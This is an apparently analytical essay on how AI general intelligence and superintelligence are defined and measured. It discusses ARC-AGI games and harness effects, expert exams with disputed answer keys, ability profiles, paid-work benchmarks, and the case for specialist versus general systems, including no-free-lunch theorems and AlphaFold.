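A better example is the list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He made about 1,179 conjectures, and mathematicians have settled roughly 41% of them. Smith quotes a report that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved in a few months. In most cases, the tools had found solutions, or parts of them, in the existing literature. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human help.

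The mathematician Terence Tao said that people would not go through 1,000 problems to find the 12 easiest, but that AI systems more or less do. A system can try 20 known techniques on each problem, which makes 20,000 attempts. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 worked, it would solve 20 problems. This would not require exceptional depth, only knowledge of all 20 techniques and more patience than people have. Tao compared AI's contribution to mathematics at the time to that of a junior co-author.

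These were mostly obscure problems that experts had not bothered to solve. Smith thinks many small results can add up to a large advance, and that one of them will occasionally matter a great deal. That is plausible, but he also admits that much of the extra research people were producing with AI seemed low-quality.

Mathematics has since become a poor test of breadth without depth. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs from 2026 that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs, and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Systems that can do this are deep as well as broad, at least in mathematics, so their discoveries are not evidence of what System B could do. System B would probably make some discoveries, in gaps between fields and on problems nobody had time for, but not those that require an idea beyond the average practitioner.

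### Running many copies

A person who learns a job can do it in only one place at a time. Genewein and colleagues list perfect copying among the advantages of digital intelligence. A copy has the original's memories as well as its program, so it is already fully trained, and operators can start or stop copies as needed. Genewein and colleagues count even millions of copies working together as a single ASI if their combined performance is good enough.

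They estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently programs use it, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, more spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. Ten years of tenfold growth would make effective compute ten billion times larger. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. They regard each factor as uncertain, and spending in particular may not keep growing so fast.

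Copies help most when there is a lot of ordinary work. The experts in DeepMind's standard for ASI could do 200,000 person-years of work, or 400 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. About 46,000 copies working day and night at human speed could supply those hours in one year. If each copy could do only average work, they would match the experts in hours but not in ability. They would still beat any individual and many companies at divisible work, so some writers would call them a collective superintelligence.

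Twenty thousand people also vary in skill, unlike 20,000 copies of the same system. Suppose practitioners' scores in an occupation follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12. A random group of 20,000 practitioners then has about an 83% chance of including somebody who scores 95 or more, while 20,000 copies of System B all score 50. This is partly why Ngo's (t, n)-AGI, which has to beat any group of n people, becomes harder to achieve as the group grows.

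Copies can make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. If a system has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 1,000 copies trying once each have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 copies have a 99% chance. This works when the correct answer can be recognised reliably, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It is much less useful for a business strategy, where somebody still has to choose among 5,000 suggestions. More copies will not help if the problem needs an idea that the system would never have.

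The largest effect of copying may come from learning. Genewein and colleagues expect copies to share what they learn, and Aguirre notes that developers can merge the skills of separate neural networks. If 1,000 copies of System B each spent three years becoming an expert in a different occupation and could then combine what they had learned, the resulting system would be an expert in all 1,000, while a person would have mastered one in the same time. This assumes that System B can learn well enough to become an expert, and that merging so many skills would not damage any of them.

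## Tests against ordinary people and against specialists

System B is imaginary, but researchers compare real systems with both untrained adults and specialists. Some tests use puzzles that most people could attempt without preparation, and others use problems that only a few people in the world could solve. In mid-2025, AI systems scored about 5% or less on the hardest tests of both kinds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored nearly full marks on one test of each kind.

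### Puzzles for untrained people

Chollet's grid puzzles, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, and their 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, have the same format. Each puzzle usually has two to five example pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle whose grid contains coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes in it. The solver has to crop the grid to the frame, resize each shape, and put it into the hole with the same outline. Someone who notices only that shapes go into holes will find that they do not fit. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need just one rule, such as "objects fall down", and people can often solve them almost instantly.

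To find out what ordinary people could do, ARC Prize paid 407 volunteers to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions, with a $5 bonus for each correct solution. Every puzzle in the final test sets had been solved by at least two people. The volunteers' jobs and their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles had no clear relationship with their results, which suggests that solving the puzzles does not depend on specialist training.

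ARC Prize can therefore claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. People solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. Requiring just two people to solve a puzzle also lets in some that are too hard for most people. If one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will succeed.

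In May 2025, the best AI models solved 3% of ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues regarded any score below 5% as probably noise. Fourteen months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model scored 90.4%.

Some of this improvement may have come from preparation. The puzzle files store colours as digits. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions had mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its next test, calls this strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The model then has much less to work out during the test.

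Brute force was already a problem with the first set of puzzles, because a machine may be able to solve a puzzle with computing power alone, without the reasoning a person would need. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

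Winning is not enough for a high score, because the number of actions also counts. For each completed level, the basic formula is

> level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A system completes the first four in 20 actions each but fails the last. It gets 25% for each completed level because it used twice as many actions as people. The levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the system scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 × 25%, or about 17%. A system that beats the human baseline on a level gets a little extra credit for that level, but its total score cannot exceed 100%.

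Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a score of 100% represents a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

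In a forum post, momom2 complained that this method gives humans a high score by definition and prevents the test from measuring superhuman ability. Both points are largely right, and they matter for judging whether a system has overtaken the average person. They matter less for comparing models, since every model is scored against the same baseline.

The human baseline has also changed, though the leading model scored below 1% under both versions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the models with 0.37%. The April revision of ARC Prize's paper uses the median player instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

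The best score then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models and 99.9% under conditions designed around OpenAI's features.

### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model receives and keeps. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it writes. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses the record when it grows too long.

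The table gives Astra's scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
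| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no extra reasoning and the better memory beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness by 34 points. In this test, remembering earlier conclusions helped more than thinking longer about each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", a model can still work things out in its notes over many turns. This may explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. At low effort, it may have put more of its thinking where the harness would discard it.

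Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months. Sol's score also depended heavily on its harness. OpenAI reported a threefold gain on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. But the people in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move, so letting the machine remember its reasoning seems fairer when comparing it with them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

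A harness can also contain the solution to the problem. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule for what help is acceptable. The rule allows settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the test, but not a harness that was built to solve the test or contains knowledge of its format.

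ARC Prize uses the Duke result to argue that the models' ability to perceive the games did not hold them back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite view. The Duke result does not settle this, because the harness let the model run programs to extract information from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive the game as well as plan. A person sees a picture where a model may receive 4,096 numbers, so a low score could mean that the model reads pictures badly in that form, even if it reasons well.

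### What Astra did better than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

Astra often represented a game with a compact set of symbols. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn number, the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run programs. It built a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize keeps that result separate from the human comparison because its human players had neither programming tools nor a scratch pad.

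The score counts actions in the game but not computation. Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $315 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did but cost far more, so a system like it could meet a definition of superintelligence that limits actions but fail one that limits money.

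It is also unclear how much of the improvement carries over to other problems. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without using any of the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

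Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test cannot show what Anthropic did. If he is right, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from skill at one type of game. Such skill would still count as learning, but it would be much narrower than the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Exams for specialists

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them academics or researchers, contributed questions. One question requires translating an ancient inscription in Palmyrene script, and another is about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird.

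OpenAI's o1 scored about 9% at launch. The organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so low scores were partly guaranteed. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools.

No single expert could come close to 37.5% on the whole exam. A classicist might translate the inscription but would know no more about hummingbird tendons than anyone else. The people who wrote the questions would, as a group, score close to 100%, because each could answer their own. The exam therefore has no percentage that represents "human level".

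A high score on the exam would not prove expertise in research either, because the exam tests broad expert knowledge much better than in-depth expert work. Its questions have short, known answers, whereas a specialist often has to decide which question is worth asking, find out why a method failed, or judge weak evidence.

Some of the exam's official answers are also disputed. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. The exam's organisers later put the share of disputed questions in such subjects at about 18%. If 18% of an answer key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 82%, and a system that scores 95% has probably learned some of the wrong answers.

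FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, had a similar problem. It began in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems.

QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the tier could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

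The corrections prevent an exact comparison of the first and latest scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%. The models of 2025 scored 5%, so they were also failing valid problems.

Epoch AI also compared a model with people, though on easier FrontierMath problems. In 2025, it gave eight teams of mathematics students and subject experts four and a half hours to work on 23 problems, with access to the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. The model therefore beat the average team but not all the teams combined. Many definitions of superintelligence differ in the same way, in which group of people they compare a system with.

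FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a large number, so a model can sometimes find the right answer without a full proof. The problem writers also have to know the answers. Once a system gets nearly everything right, such a test cannot measure whether it is slightly better than the problem writers or a thousand times better. Measuring ability beyond that level requires problems that people have not solved, as in the mathematical research that Genewein and colleagues cite.

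### Scores for separate abilities

A single score does not show what a system is bad at, so *A Definition of AGI* scores ten abilities separately. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. If people who are good at one kind of test are usually good at another, the two probably depend on a shared ability. The table gives two models' scores out of 10 for each ability.

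| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the increase came from reasoning, mathematics and the use of sounds and pictures. GPT-5 still scored zero on storing new memories. It could use information within a conversation, but it did not learn from experience as an employee does. Both models are now old, so the table shows how their abilities differed but is not an estimate of Astra's score.

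The total score can be very misleading. Two office assistants could each score 90 out of 100, the first with 9 out of 10 for each of the ten abilities, and the second with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories. On Monday morning the second would seem better at almost everything. By Friday it would have forgotten its colleagues' names, the filing system and every correction since Monday, and the first would be much more useful.

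Combining the scores in another way does not solve the problem. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. But if the second assistant improved from 0 to 1 out of 10 at storing memories, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 79%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 90% to 91%. It is better to publish all ten scores, because the ordinary average barely reflects the weakness and the geometric mean exaggerates the first small improvement.

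Burnell and colleagues propose doing this with a different list of abilities. Eight of the ten are perception, producing speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and the control needed to plan and change course. The other two, problem solving and social understanding, combine several of these.

A system and the sample of secondary-educated adults would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. A system might reach the 99th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning. Burnell and colleagues expect systems to have many different profiles of strengths and weaknesses, citing a 2026 paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris on the uneven abilities of AI systems. They think a serious weakness in even one ability would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can.

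These measurements are hard to get. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with three imaginary systems and find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social understanding and knowledge of one's own thinking. These gaps could make a system's abilities look more even than they are, because the tests would miss some of its weaknesses. A percentile also depends on who is in the sample. A system at the 90th percentile of adults in legal reasoning could be near the bottom among lawyers.

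### Results on paid work

Employers care more about the quality of the work than about separate abilities. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to write a legal brief, draw up an engineering plan or prepare a spreadsheet. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

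On the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI used for its main results, evaluators judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. The company published no GDPval score for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The omission is notable because OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work.

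The Remote Labor Index gave a very different result. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations, building designs and video games. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

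Within a few weeks of each other, one test suggested that AI could match professionals nearly half the time, and the other suggested that it hardly ever could. The tests used different kinds of jobs. GDPval gives a model clear instructions and the files it needs, and its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often involved several kinds of file, as well as sound, video or three-dimensional models. An agent could do most of such a project well and still fail because one file would not open or a house looked different in two drawings.

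Neither result measures the share of all paid work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out much of the work that comes before a task has clear instructions, such as finding out what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design and audiovisual work but no work that requires the freelancer to deal with the client throughout. The 2.5% result also comes from 2025 agents, so it is not evidence that Astra would fail the same projects.

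### What the results prove about general intelligence

In the February 2026 *Nature* comment, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues used test results of this kind to support their claim that generally intelligent machines already exist. They argue that a machine need not be perfect or universal to be generally intelligent, because people are neither.

Chen and colleagues sort evidence of intelligence into several levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation and schoolwork, and the next includes expert performance, such as solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They consider the evidence at these two levels enough. They do not require a superhuman level, which would include revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly any people reach it. We decide that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without examining their brains,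 and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

Models that did well in expert exams failed almost all of the freelance projects, which supports the objection on Gary Marcus's newsletter that benchmark scores do not prove general intelligence. But this is a stronger argument about reliability at work than about intelligence. Most people would also fail to produce a professional animation, however long they had, and Chen and colleagues could point out that we do not call them unintelligent.

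A more basic disagreement is whether intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns. Critics of current systems often point out that a child learns from far less experience than a language model does. Chen and colleagues reply that whether a system has an ability is a separate question from how much effort it took to acquire it. Chollet, however, defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. The two sides could agree on every score in this section and still disagree about whether a model trained on almost everything people have written was intelligent or just extremely well prepared.

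ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test learning directly. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which released data from 458 participants, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra later beat the human baseline on nearly every level. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that the model had effectively reached human parity on the test and was a meaningful step change in how efficiently models learn new environments.

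ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it was not changing its standard. Its position is also logically consistent. If any general intelligence should be able to learn these games, failing them is evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but a system that passes might still be unable to learn something else, such as how to run a school.

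ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The weakness of this definition is that no single test could show that AGI had arrived, because nobody can test every skill. ARC Prize therefore keeps making new tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, and treats the shrinking supply of such tests as the evidence for AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where there may be no human baseline like the one it used for the games, because most members of the public do not invent anything in a 90-minute session.

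## Whether specialist systems outperform general ones

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv define advanced AI by its ability to learn, as ARC Prize does, but they want to drop the word "general". Their 2026 position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal of AI research and contains no experiments of its own. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper proposes measuring an SAI by how fast it acquires new skills.

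LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and focuses on systems that make predictions from an abstract picture of the world (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The position paper recommends systems of this kind, so he has a stake in its conclusion. But SAI does not require that design, and we can judge the argument for specialists separately.

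### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues regard Magnus Carlsen's chess as good only by human standards, and LeCun often points out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at the game. Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment that LeCun used to illustrate the idea that human learning is specialised. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a device scrambled them in a baby, always in the same way. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual areas are set up to receive signals from neighbouring points close together. Nobody has done the experiment, but it makes clear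 what it would mean for human learning to be specialised.

A system that uses a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. With infinitely many tasks, each task's share would shrink to zero. Training on several tasks together can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. This can happen because training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and two tasks may require opposite changes to the same number. A system that handles only one kind of planning problem can also use shortcuts that a fully general planner cannot, and general planning problems can take impossibly long to solve in the worst case.

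Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods based on more computation tend to beat methods based on human expertise. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but they still expect that system to do better if it works only on proteins. Their argument differs from that of Feigenbaum, whose followers made programs such as MYCIN powerful by writing down what experts knew.

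### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The mathematical support for specialists comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose an algorithm looks for the best of a finite number of options, such as the highest point on a map, by checking one at a time and never repeating. All such algorithms do equally well on average if we count every possible way of assigning values to the options equally. In an earlier paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, they wrote that, loosely speaking, an algorithm that beats another on some problems must lose to it on exactly as many others. A similar theorem shows that every method of learning from examples is 50% accurate on yes-or-no cases it has not seen, when averaged over every possible set of right answers.

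Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland explain the result with a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. For example, one rule calculates x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and takes the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9. If all the rules are equally likely, the obvious guess is no better than any other.

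Under the theorem's assumptions, a program designed for proteins and a program designed for everything both do no better on average than random guessing. A specialist has an advantage only when we already know that the problems it will face are the kind it was designed for.

The assumption of equal likelihood also matters. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. All algorithms have the same average performance on a finite set of equally likely problems if, and only if, the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for each problem it contains, it also contains every problem made by shuffling that problem's values among the options. A set of maps, for example, would have to include every version made by cutting a map into squares and rearranging them. On real maps, the ground next to a mountain top is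 usually high, so an algorithm that walks uphill does better than one that picks points at random. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set. Children, for example, don't have to learn to see from the shuffled pictures that LeCun's scrambled eye would produce.

Real problems may share a broader property than smoothness. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data is usually simple, meaning that a short program can reproduce it, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training. To test whether one design could work in unrelated fields, they arranged tables of data, including airline delay records, as images and trained image-recognition networks on them. Neighbouring cells in these images are unrelated,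 yet the networks learned to predict new cases, and the researchers could prove limits on their error rates. This shows that one design can be useful far from its original purpose, but not that an image network is the best way to predict delays.

Wolpert warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that showing some real problems to be likelier than others does not, by itself, establish which algorithm to use. Someone still has to assume what the likely problems have in common. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience cannot supply this assumption on its own, because predicting what kind of problem will come next is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to it too. Yampolskiy thought that an AI able to choose among many algorithms would escape the theorem, but for the same reason it would not if every problem were equally likely. Choosing does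 work well on real data, however. Goldblum and colleagues found that the benefit of testing many methods on held-out data and picking the best quickly outweighed the small overhead.

A general system can do almost as well as a specialist if computing time is unlimited. Suppose a system starts with 1,024 specialist predictors, gives them equal weight, and then shifts weight towards those that predict well. By a standard result that Ebtekar and colleagues use, its total loss will exceed the best specialist's by at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, which is the loss from guessing ten fair coin tosses. This limit stays the same however many predictions the system makes. But the system has to run all 1,024 specialists, which takes about 1,024 times as much computation as running only the best one.

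Their main theorem covers an ideal predictor that, much like AIXI, considers every possible program. Apart from a fixed constant, a specialist can beat this predictor only by as much as it contains information about the data that the predictor cannot look up. If both have the same background information, nearly all of the advantage disappears. No computer can run the ideal predictor, so the theorem does not refute the argument from limited resources. It does mean that any advantage specialists have comes from limited resources or better information, not from generality being mathematically impossible.

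### General or universal intelligence

In December 2025, before the position paper appeared, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*.

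Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis instead calls a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He was less impressed by Magnus Carlsen's skill at chess than by people having invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

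Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a general-purpose computer. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both standards have trouble separating broad systems from narrow ones. A cheap laptop with enough memory can carry out any computation, but it cannot learn anything until somebody gives it a program for learning. The "tiny sliver" description fits every finite system. A mouse, a person and any superintelligence we could build would all solve a vanishingly small share of possible problems, so this is no reason to single out people as narrow. A better measure is the share of useful problems a system can solve or learn to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues include this restriction in their own definition,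 which requires an SAI to learn tasks outside the human range only if those tasks "have utility", but they do not define utility.

LeCun objects mostly to the word. He told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would someday be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that he preferred the term "artificial super intelligence" because it assumes nothing about human intelligence.

### Dividing a budget

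Whether limited resources favour specialists depends on how much the tasks have in common and on which budgets we compare. Suppose a developer wants systems for ten jobs. Each job needs its own training, and all ten may also need the same 80 units of basic training in reading, arithmetic and common knowledge. The table shows how many units remain for each job.

| System | If the jobs share 80 units of basic training | If the jobs share nothing |
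|---|---|---|
| A specialist with 100 units | 20 | 100 |
| A generalist with 100 units | 2 | 10 |
| A generalist with 1,000 units, the price of ten specialists | 92 | 100 |

The generalist does far worse at each job than the specialist if it has only one specialist's budget. If it has the combined budget of all ten specialists, it can spend 4.6 times as much on each job as they can, because it does the basic training only once. If the jobs share nothing, it can only equal the specialists, and negative transfer would make it worse than them. Goldfeder and colleagues compare systems with equal budgets, which is fair to someone who needs only one job done. A company that needs all ten would compare the generalist with the whole set of specialists.

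Machine translation provided an early example of both sharing and interference. In 2019 Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google trained one model to translate between English and 102 other languages. Compared with separate models for each pair, it did better on languages with little training text but worse on those with a lot. Yanping Huang and colleagues, also at Google, then reported that a single model with six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, beat the separate models in all the languages they tested. It was much larger than any of those models, which suggests that extra capacity can overcome interference.

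### AlphaFold and its rivals

The best case for specialists is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it entered a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The developers reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide) for the protein's main chain, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

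Much of AlphaFold's design makes sense only for proteins. It compares a protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are probably near each other in the folded shape. It also keeps an estimate for every pair of positions and adjusts the estimates in groups of three, since the distances between any three points must be able to form a triangle.

Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold an archetypal example of the advantage of specialising. It shows how capable a specialist system can be, but the programs it beat in 2020 were also protein-folding specialists. Wider scope helped a later version, AlphaFold 3 (2024), which handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs as well as proteins. Its developers reported that it predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than programs designed only for that task. LeCun himself told Manyika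 that current protein models are "really specialized", and that he hoped for more generic ones, which scientists could train on data from many sources and then adapt to a particular experiment.

In olympiad mathematics, general systems overtook a specialist within a year. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

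A year later, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, with proofs written in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general-purpose model. The comparison with AlphaProof is imperfect because the two contests had different problems and Google had given Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs. A computer could also confirm AlphaProof's proofs, while people had to grade the prose, and the scores do not reflect this advantage. But general models have kept improving, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

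OpenAI published a closer comparison for programming in 2025. It had trained a version of its o1 model specially for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and its engineers wrote a strategy for choosing which of the model's programs to submit. This specialist system scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Submitting programs at random would have earned about 156, so the strategy helped. But o3, a later general model with much more training, scored about 396 points on the same problems without any such strategy, enough for a gold medal. A better general model can therefore make careful specialised engineering unnecessary.

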